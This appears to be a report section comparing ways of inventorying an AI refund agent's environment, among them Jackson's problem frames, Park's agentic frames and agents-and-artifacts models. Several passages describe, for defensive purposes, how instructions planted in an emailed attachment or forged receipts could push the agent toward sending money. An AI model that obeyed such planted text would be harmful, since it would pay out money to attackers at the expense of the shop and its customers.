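Around 2000, well before carmakers began writing detailed ODDs, software engineers were working out how to describe the surroundings of ordinary programs. Researchers were doing the same for multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs work alongside one another. Both groups paid more attention to how each part of the surroundings responds, or whether it acts by itself or waits to be used, than to whether it moves. Others listed properties of the surroundings without sorting them into categories.

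Four of the refund agent's items fit awkwardly under ISO's headings: the order database, the rate limit, the text in an emailed attachment and the courier's AI agent. That makes them a good test of these approaches.

### Jackson's causal, biddable and lexical domains

The software engineer Michael Jackson, in *Problem Analysis and Structure* (2000), complained that developers describe their programs and neglect the world in which those programs have to succeed. He expanded the approach into a book, *Problem Frames*, in 2001. It rests on three descriptions. The requirement states what the customer wants to be true in the world. The domain properties state what is true there whatever the program does, and the specification states what the program does where it meets the world. The development succeeds if

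specification ∧ domain properties ⇒ requirement

In Jackson's example, people want a lift to come when they press a button. The program can only read buttons and sensors and switch the motor on. The lift comes because of a domain property, the fact that the motor winds a cable.

For the refund agent, the requirement is that a customer who is owed £60 receives it once. The agent can only call the payments interface. If that interface pays again on every repeated call, an agent that retries exactly as specified can still pay twice. An ODD is largely a list of the domain properties that a safety case relies on, so Jackson's formula also explains why the list matters.

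Jackson sorts the parts of the world, which he calls domains, by how they respond.

| Type | Meaning | Jackson's example | What a developer has to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | One event regularly leads to another | A lift's motor and winding gear | Breakdowns |
| Biddable | People whom a developer can instruct but not compel | A pilot, or the user of a cash machine | Mistakes and disobedience |
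| Lexical | Data, which matters for its meaning | A database on a disk | Requests that make no sense, such as deleting a record that doesn't exist |

The order database is lexical under this scheme, and it no longer matters that its contents change while its address stays the same. But the scheme creates a new dispute because, as Jackson points out, every lexical domain is also physically causal. An engineer checking refund amounts would call the database lexical, while one worried about a crash halfway through an update would call it causal.

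Jackson accepts this, describing the distinctions as subjective and dependent on the purpose of the analysis. *POE-Δ* (2025), a framework for managing change that builds on his work, likewise allows two people to divide the same problem into different domains. That is reasonable for a team thinking through one design, but less so for a standard, because ISO wants every developer to classify an attribute the same way.

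### Limits, delays and tracking pages in Jackson's terms

Jackson would treat the rate limit as a fact about a domain, the payments interface, rather than as a domain itself. He also separates unchanging truths from changing states. A cap of 60 calls a minute is a truth about the interface, at least for the length of a refund, and the number of calls left at any moment is a state. Under ISO's headings, only the cap fitted under scenery, whereas Jackson's approach puts both in one description.

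Some actions break a domain, and Jackson advises developers to assume nothing about how it behaves afterwards. Reversing a lift's motor while it is running is one example. A single call over the cap is another, if the payments company responds by suspending the shop's account. In that case the harness should block any call over the cap, because waiting and retrying won't restore the account.

Jackson normally lets two domains share an event, as when a passenger's press of a button is also an event for the lift. If the connection between them adds delays or errors that make this unrealistic, the connection becomes a domain too. The network between the refund agent and the payments interface would therefore have its own entry, and an engineer writing it would have to consider the moment when the interface has issued the refund but the agent hasn't yet received confirmation. A latency limit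 of five seconds doesn't by itself prompt anyone to consider that moment.

Jackson's longest example is a parcel-sorting system. A machine reads each parcel's label, and the parcel then slides down a branching set of pipes. Sensors further down detect that a parcel has passed but not which one, so the computer keeps a queue for each pipe and uses it to infer which parcel passed. If one parcel overtook another, the queue would be wrong. Jackson therefore insists that the world and a model of it are separate domains.

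The courier's tracking page is a model of this kind. Scholtes and colleagues separated a traffic jam from the radio message about it for a similar reason. Jackson also lists ways a model can go wrong, each of which suggests a different check.

| Source of error | On the tracking page | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The model lags behind events | Drivers' scans reach the page hours later | Look again the next morning |
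| An assumption fails | A scan at the door didn't mean that the customer had the parcel | Ask for a photograph or signature |
| The model has features that the world lacks | A blank status, though the parcel must be somewhere | Treat a blank as "unknown", not as "lost" |

In the later paper *Problem frames and software engineering*, Jackson (2005) distinguishes local problems from ubiquitous ones. A bridge designer has to study one particular river, including its currents and shipping, whereas a carmaker designs for roads in general and can look up most of what it needs in standard references. This helps explain how a whole industry can share one taxonomy of roads.

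Building the refund agent is a local problem if one shop builds it for itself, because its engineers can examine the actual database. A company that sells the same agent to a thousand shops faces a ubiquitous problem without the standard references, since nobody has catalogued how shops' databases behave the way engineers have catalogued roads.

### Context, interaction and verification

Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, adapts Jackson's approach to agents that run on language models. Park treats the model as a black box that developers can't fully control from the inside, and concludes that they should focus on structuring the world around it.

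Park keeps the three types but changes two of them. Biddable domains include anything that can refuse because of its own autonomy or business constraints, so they don't have to be human. Lexical domains become static information for the agent to consult, such as manuals and logs. Jackson's lexical domains also included documents that a user edits. The refund agent both reads and changes its order database, so the database fits Jackson's version better than Park's.

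Park then divides the agent's "workplace" by the use the agent makes of each part:

- The context and knowledge domain holds facts, manuals and memories of earlier cases. The agent uses them to turn a vague request into a precise one.
- The interaction domain contains the systems and people through which the agent changes things.
- The verification and approval domain supplies evidence that a change happened and that somebody wanted it.

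A notation from program verification ties these together:

{*S<sub>t</sub>*} *A* {*K*<sub>*t*+1</sub>}

*S<sub>t</sub>* is the precise instruction the agent has worked out at time *t*, *A* is the action, and *K*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is what the agent may treat as confirmed afterwards. In the kettle example, *S<sub>t</sub>* might be "return £60 to the card used for this order", and *A* is the call to the payments interface. The agent should see the refund in the payment provider's own records before adding it to *K*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, even if the call returns "success".

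Park calls that a callback, a check on whether something happened. In a separate step, which Park calls "confirm", someone other than the agent that acted must judge whether the result was what people wanted. The approving supervisor, who had no heading under BSI's rule for dispatchers, clearly fits here.

One of Park's two worked examples is a travel assistant. An employee asks it to prepare for a trip to Busan, and it makes provisional bookings with airlines and hotels. It then watches the company's mail system for the tickets. The mail system is both a causal domain and a channel for verification.

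The refund agent's order database would belong to all three parts, because the agent reads the record for context, changes it during interaction, and may read it again for verification. This overlap exposes a weak check. If the agent reads back its own entry of "£60 refunded", it confirms only that the entry was saved. To check whether the money moved, it needs evidence from a system it doesn't write to.

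Attachment text causes more trouble because Park intends the context domain to anchor the agent's reasoning, which is right for the refund policy but wrong for a file from a stranger. The verification domain is vulnerable too, since anyone can send an email that looks like a ticket or a payment receipt. In both domains, a shop that used Park's scheme would have to separate text it vouches for from text anybody could have written.

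The full specification has five entries, and it finds room for several items that ISO's headings don't cover.

| Entry | What it states | From the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The result the organisation wants | Customers who qualify get their money once |
| Workplace | The systems and people the agent deals with | Order database, customer, courier's AI agent |
| Scope | What the agent may and may not do | The £200 limit |
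| Operational context | Knowledge, memory and the constraints of its tools | Refund policy, notes from earlier cases, the rate limit |
| Evaluation method | How to check and approve results | The provider's payment records, the supervisor |

The border between the agent and its workplace is still unclear in places. Park's other example is a factory system where one agent beside a motor stops it in an emergency, while a central agent diagnoses faults and orders parts. The specification lists the agent beside the motor as part of the workplace, but the diagram shows it as half of the system doing the job. The courier's agent is easier to classify because another company runs it.

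Park offers these examples as illustrations, reports no trial, and is looking for industrial partners to run one. The theoretical claim is also too strong. Park writes that repeated checking brings the agent inevitably to its requirement *R*, and presents this formula as proof:

lim<sub>*t*→*T*</sub> {*S<sub>t</sub>*, *K*<sub>*t*+1</sub>} ⊢ *R*

The formula includes no derivation of its claim that the agent converges. If the agent sends £60 to a fraudster, repeatedly verifying the payment won't get the money back.

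### Whether a tool that runs on a language model is causal or biddable

Suppose the refund agent translates complaints with a tool that runs on a language model. The tool responds only when called, as a causal domain would, but it may translate the same complaint in two different ways and might decline to translate an abusive one.

A domain can refuse requests and still be causal. An ordinary payments interface can decline an expired card, and Park classes airline booking systems as causal even though they reject bookings when a flight is full. A causal domain can also be unpredictable, since Jackson warns that such domains are often unreliable. For example, brakes fail, and the magnetic stripes on cards wear out.

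Jackson's treatment of people is more helpful. Train drivers nearly always follow their instructions, so he lets developers assume correct behaviour in the main design and deal with lapses separately, much as they would for a machine. He doesn't let them assume this of cash machine users, so the design has to allow for anything those users are physically able to do.

Applying this to software means asking how far the shop can rely on each tool or agent, whatever it runs on. If the translation tool has handled thousands of test complaints well, the engineers can treat it like the train driver and add a separate check for bad translations. The courier's agent may run on the same model, but it is more like the stranger at the cash machine, so the shop should plan for any message that its channel allows.

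### Physical, communication and social environments

Researchers on multi-agent systems had trouble agreeing on what an environment was. In *Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems*, Weyns, Omicini and Odell (2006) observed that nobody had defined the term well and that developers often handled the environment implicitly or case by case.

A few years earlier, Odell, Parunak and colleagues had urged designers in *Modeling Agents and their Environment* to consider both the physical and the communicational aspects of an agent's environment. In their scheme, the physical environment supplies the laws that govern what agents can do, and the communication environment lets agents exchange information. A social environment is a communication environment in which agents coordinate with one another.

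For a refund agent, "physical" has to mean the records and services that determine what an action does. With that definition, each of the four items has an entry in every column.

| Item | Physical | Communication | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Which changes it accepts | The format of a query | Which customers' records the agent may open |
| Rate limit | The capacity it protects | Calls per minute | How many copies of the agent share the allowance |
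| Attachment text | A stored file | The words in it | Whether the author may instruct the agent |
| Courier's AI agent | The service it runs on | Message format and delay | Whom it works for |

This makes it a poor sorting scheme, since an engineer looking for the rate limit would have to read all three columns. It works better as a set of questions to ask about each item. The attachment is the clearest example. Its file opens normally and its sentences are grammatical, so the first two columns contain nothing alarming. An engineer would notice only in the third column that the attachment's author has no authority over the agent.

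### Agents and artifacts

Omicini, Ricci and Viroli (2008), in *Artifacts in the A&A meta-model for multi-agent systems*, divide a system into agents, which act, and artifacts, which are meant for agents to use. They define an agent as an autonomous computational entity, meaning that it controls its own activity and has some criterion, such as a goal, for directing it. Others can send an agent information but can't operate it, and it can say "no". An artifact is a computational entity with a function given by its designer but no goals of its own. Their examples of things in the environment for agents to use include databases and web pages.

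The order database is plainly an artifact, however often its contents change, and so is the translation tool. Omicini and colleagues consider predictable behaviour desirable in an artifact but leave it out of the definition, so a tool doesn't become an agent just because its answers vary. The nightly accounting job is a simple agent, since they allow for "weak" agents, whose goals are implicit in their design.

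The courier's AI agent counts as an artifact if it only answers requests for proof of delivery, and as an agent if it can also refuse them or open a claim against the customer. The courier could switch from one to the other without changing the address, so the ODD should state which one the engineers tested.

The rate limit also has a reasonable counterpart in what Omicini and colleagues call coordination artifacts, which restrict what a group of agents can do without specifying any agent's next action. Software that enforces a cap on calls restricts every copy of the refund agent at once in this way. An engineer still has to decide whether to list that software separately or treat it as part of the payments interface.

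For attachment text, it also helps to distinguish an artifact's function, the purpose its designer had in mind, from its destination, the purpose someone has when using it. A dictionary used to prop a door open has a destination its publisher never intended. An outsider who plants an instruction in an attachment designs the attachment to obtain money, but the refund agent opens it as evidence about a parcel. The function and destination conflict, and the danger comes from the function. The distinction describes the attack well but doesn't help the agent detect it.

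*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) objects to equating today's tools with artifacts. An artifact in the 2008 sense persists, with its own identity, visible properties and defined operations, whereas developers usually model a language model's tool as a call that keeps no state between uses. Still, both structure an agent's interactions with its environment, and some software frameworks already use "artifacts" for tools, interfaces and datasets.

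The objection is fair, and it suggests that a better inventory would list the order database as one artifact with two operations, "look up an order" and "mark as refunded". An engineer who lists the two as separate tools might miss that marking an order as refunded changes what the lookup returns.

The model defines both agents and artifacts as computational entities, so the customer and the supervisor are neither. It also has no separate category for latency, sale-day load or the time of day.

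### Properties in place of categories

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* instead describes an agent's environment through a series of questions. It asks whether the agent can observe everything relevant, whether an action always has the same result, and whether the world can change while the agent is deciding. It also asks whether other agents are present, whether present choices affect later ones, whether time, states and actions are discrete, and whether the agent knows the rules.

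The textbook calls a world "static" if it doesn't change while the agent is making a decision, which is different from what ISO means by "non-movable". The order database is non-movable because it keeps its address, but it is dynamic in the textbook's sense because a member of staff can edit it while the agent is thinking. An engineer can resolve the apparent conflict by recording these as two separate facts.

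Russell and Norvig also distinguish cars that a taxi should treat as agents from those it can treat as objects obeying physical laws, by whether the other car's behaviour is best explained by an aim whose success depends on what the taxi does. By that criterion, the courier's AI agent counts as an agent if it tries to avoid paying compensation, because its success depends on what the refund agent accepts. A translation tool does not count as one, since it has no aim that depends on the refund.

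*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the simulated environments in which researchers train and test agents, and describes them using eight attributes.

| Attribute | The alternatives | The refund agent's surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Programmed rules or a neural network determine what happens next | Mostly rules, but a model for the courier's agent |
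| Feedback | The agent follows a fixed plan, or adjusts as it goes | It adjusts |
| Timing | The agent acts on a running system, or researchers compare its choices with recordings | A running system |
| Observability | Full or partial | Partial, since the agent can't see the parcel |
| Stochasticity | An action has one possible result, or several | Several |
| Continuity | Actions come from a list, or take any value in a range | Mostly a list |
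| Modality | One kind of input, or several | Text, and perhaps photographs |
| Cardinality | One agent or more | More than one |

Several of these attributes have exact definitions. Li and colleagues write *P*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*) for the probability that action *a<sub>t</sub>* in state *s<sub>t</sub>* leads to state *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. An environment is deterministic if, for every state and action, one next state has probability 1. They also count an environment as nondeterministic in practice if nobody can work out these probabilities, as on the open web.

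A property list avoids disputes over where an item belongs because it doesn't put items anywhere. A set of categories gives each item *i* a single label. A list of *m* properties gives it *m* separate answers:

*i* ↦ (*p*<sub>1</sub>(*i*), *p*<sub>2</sub>(*i*), …, *p<sub>m</sub>*(*i*))

Engineers can still disagree about an answer, but they can often settle it with a test. If they disagree about whether the translation tool is deterministic, they can send it the same complaint fifty times and compare the translations. They could not use repeated calls to settle whether the tool is more like scenery, such as a lamp post, or a dynamic element, such as a lorry.

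### Why a property list is not an inventory

Both the textbook and the survey describe a whole environment at once, so their descriptions omit most of what an ODD needs. A single item can determine the description of the whole environment. The shop's systems are "dynamic" even if only the accounting job ever changes records while the agent is deciding, but an engineer can't learn from that word that the job exists, when it runs or which records it changes.

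Many different environments also get the same classification. Li and colleagues list 22 environments in which agents operate graphical interfaces, and mark all 22 as partially observable and single-agent. WebArena, which provides its own working websites, and WebVoyager, which uses live ones, also match on continuity and timing. The two differ greatly in practice because the owners of live sites can redesign them overnight. Li and colleagues mention WebVoyager's constant updates and pop-up windows when they discuss stochasticity, but even that attribute wouldn't show which site had changed.

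Old disputes can also recur in the answers. The survey marks *τ²-Bench* as having several agents but its predecessor, τ-bench, as having one, although both include a simulated customer. This is probably because the phone customers in τ²-Bench can change the state of their phones, whereas customers in τ-bench only talk. But the same label also covers τ²-Bench's retail and airline tasks, where customers only talk too.

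It helps to ask the questions about each item separately, although neither the textbook nor the survey is set up that way.

| Item | Can the agent see all of it? | Does the same action give the same result? | Can it change while the agent is deciding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | No, only the records it may open | Yes, until somebody edits the record | Yes |
| Rate limit | Sometimes, if the service reports the remaining allowance | Yes, for the same allowance | The cap no, the allowance yes |
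| Attachment text | Yes | Yes, the file opens the same way each time | No |
| Courier's AI agent | No | No | Yes |

By these answers, the attachment is the easiest of the four items, because the agent can see all of it and it never changes. It is probably also the most dangerous, because reading it can give the agent new instructions. The textbook's questions don't cover this because they date from a time when reading a file couldn't do that to a program. Jackson describes a computer as a general-purpose machine that reads a description of a particular machine and then behaves as that machine. A language model can treat outside text as part of that description, so the line between the machine and the world, which Jackson considers the most fundamental one, no longer holds. A property list for software agents therefore also has to record who can write to each item.

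Separate properties resolve the dispute over causal and biddable tools because the dispute combined two questions: whether a thing runs on a language model, and whether it can act without a call from the refund agent.

| | Acts only when the refund agent calls | Can act on its own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs on fixed rules** | Payments interface | Nightly accounting job |
| **Runs on a language model** | Translation tool | Courier's AI agent |

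The row determines how often testers should repeat a call, and the column determines whether they also need tests in which something happens that the agent didn't ask for.

### Kinds for the inventory, properties for the description

On the four tests, the approaches that sort by kind and the property lists have rather different weaknesses.

| Approach | Exclusive | Complete | Stable | Informative |
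|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson's three types | Partly: the type depends on the engineer's purpose | Mostly, if limits count as facts about domains | Yes, within one analysis | Yes: each type has typical failures |
| Park's three domains | No: one database can serve in all three | Mostly, with the other entries in the specification | No: an item's use changes between steps | Yes, for checking results |
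| Odell and colleagues | No: most items have all three aspects | Mostly | Yes | Partly: best on authority |
| Agents and artifacts | Mostly | No: omits people and background conditions | Mostly | Partly: treats a calculator and a translation model alike |
| Property lists | Not applicable | No: describe only what somebody has already listed | Partly: answers can change during a task | Yes for single items, little for whole environments |

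The two approaches can be combined by using kinds of thing to draw up the inventory and properties to describe each entry. This combination is an inference from the works above, none of which sets it out as a method. Park comes closest, by asking developers to list the domains in the workplace and mark each as causal or biddable.

The shop's engineers might start with three questions: what does the agent use, who or what acts on its own, and what lies between them? The first two come from the distinction between agents and artifacts, widened to include people, and the third comes from Jackson's rule about connections. Four of the resulting entries could look like this.

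| Item | Kind | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | Something the agent uses | Writable; staff and the accounting job can change it during a case |
| Rate limit | A fact about the payments interface | 60 calls a minute; all copies of the agent share it; exceeding it suspends the account |
| Attachment text | Something the agent uses | Fixed once it arrives; free text; anybody could have written it |
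| Courier's AI agent | Something that acts on its own | Runs on a language model; can refuse; has no right to instruct the agent |

Which kind an engineer chooses now matters less. Suppose one engineer lists the courier's agent as a tool and another lists it as a party. If both record that it runs on a language model, can refuse and has no right to give orders, they will write much the same tests. If the scheme had relied on the heading alone, the first engineer might have tested the agent with only one call.

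This method takes more paperwork, since fourteen items with six properties each require 84 answers, many of them trivial. The shop could drop any property whose answer wouldn't change a test or a limit. For the refund policy, for instance, it could keep the question of who can edit it and drop the question of whether it is deterministic.

The prompts also leave out conditions that aren't tied to any one thing. An engineer thinking about what lies between the agent and the payments interface might list sale-day load, but probably wouldn't list midnight, when a customer's refund window closes. The inventory needs a fourth prompt, such as "what affects many of these things at once?", which would cover both.
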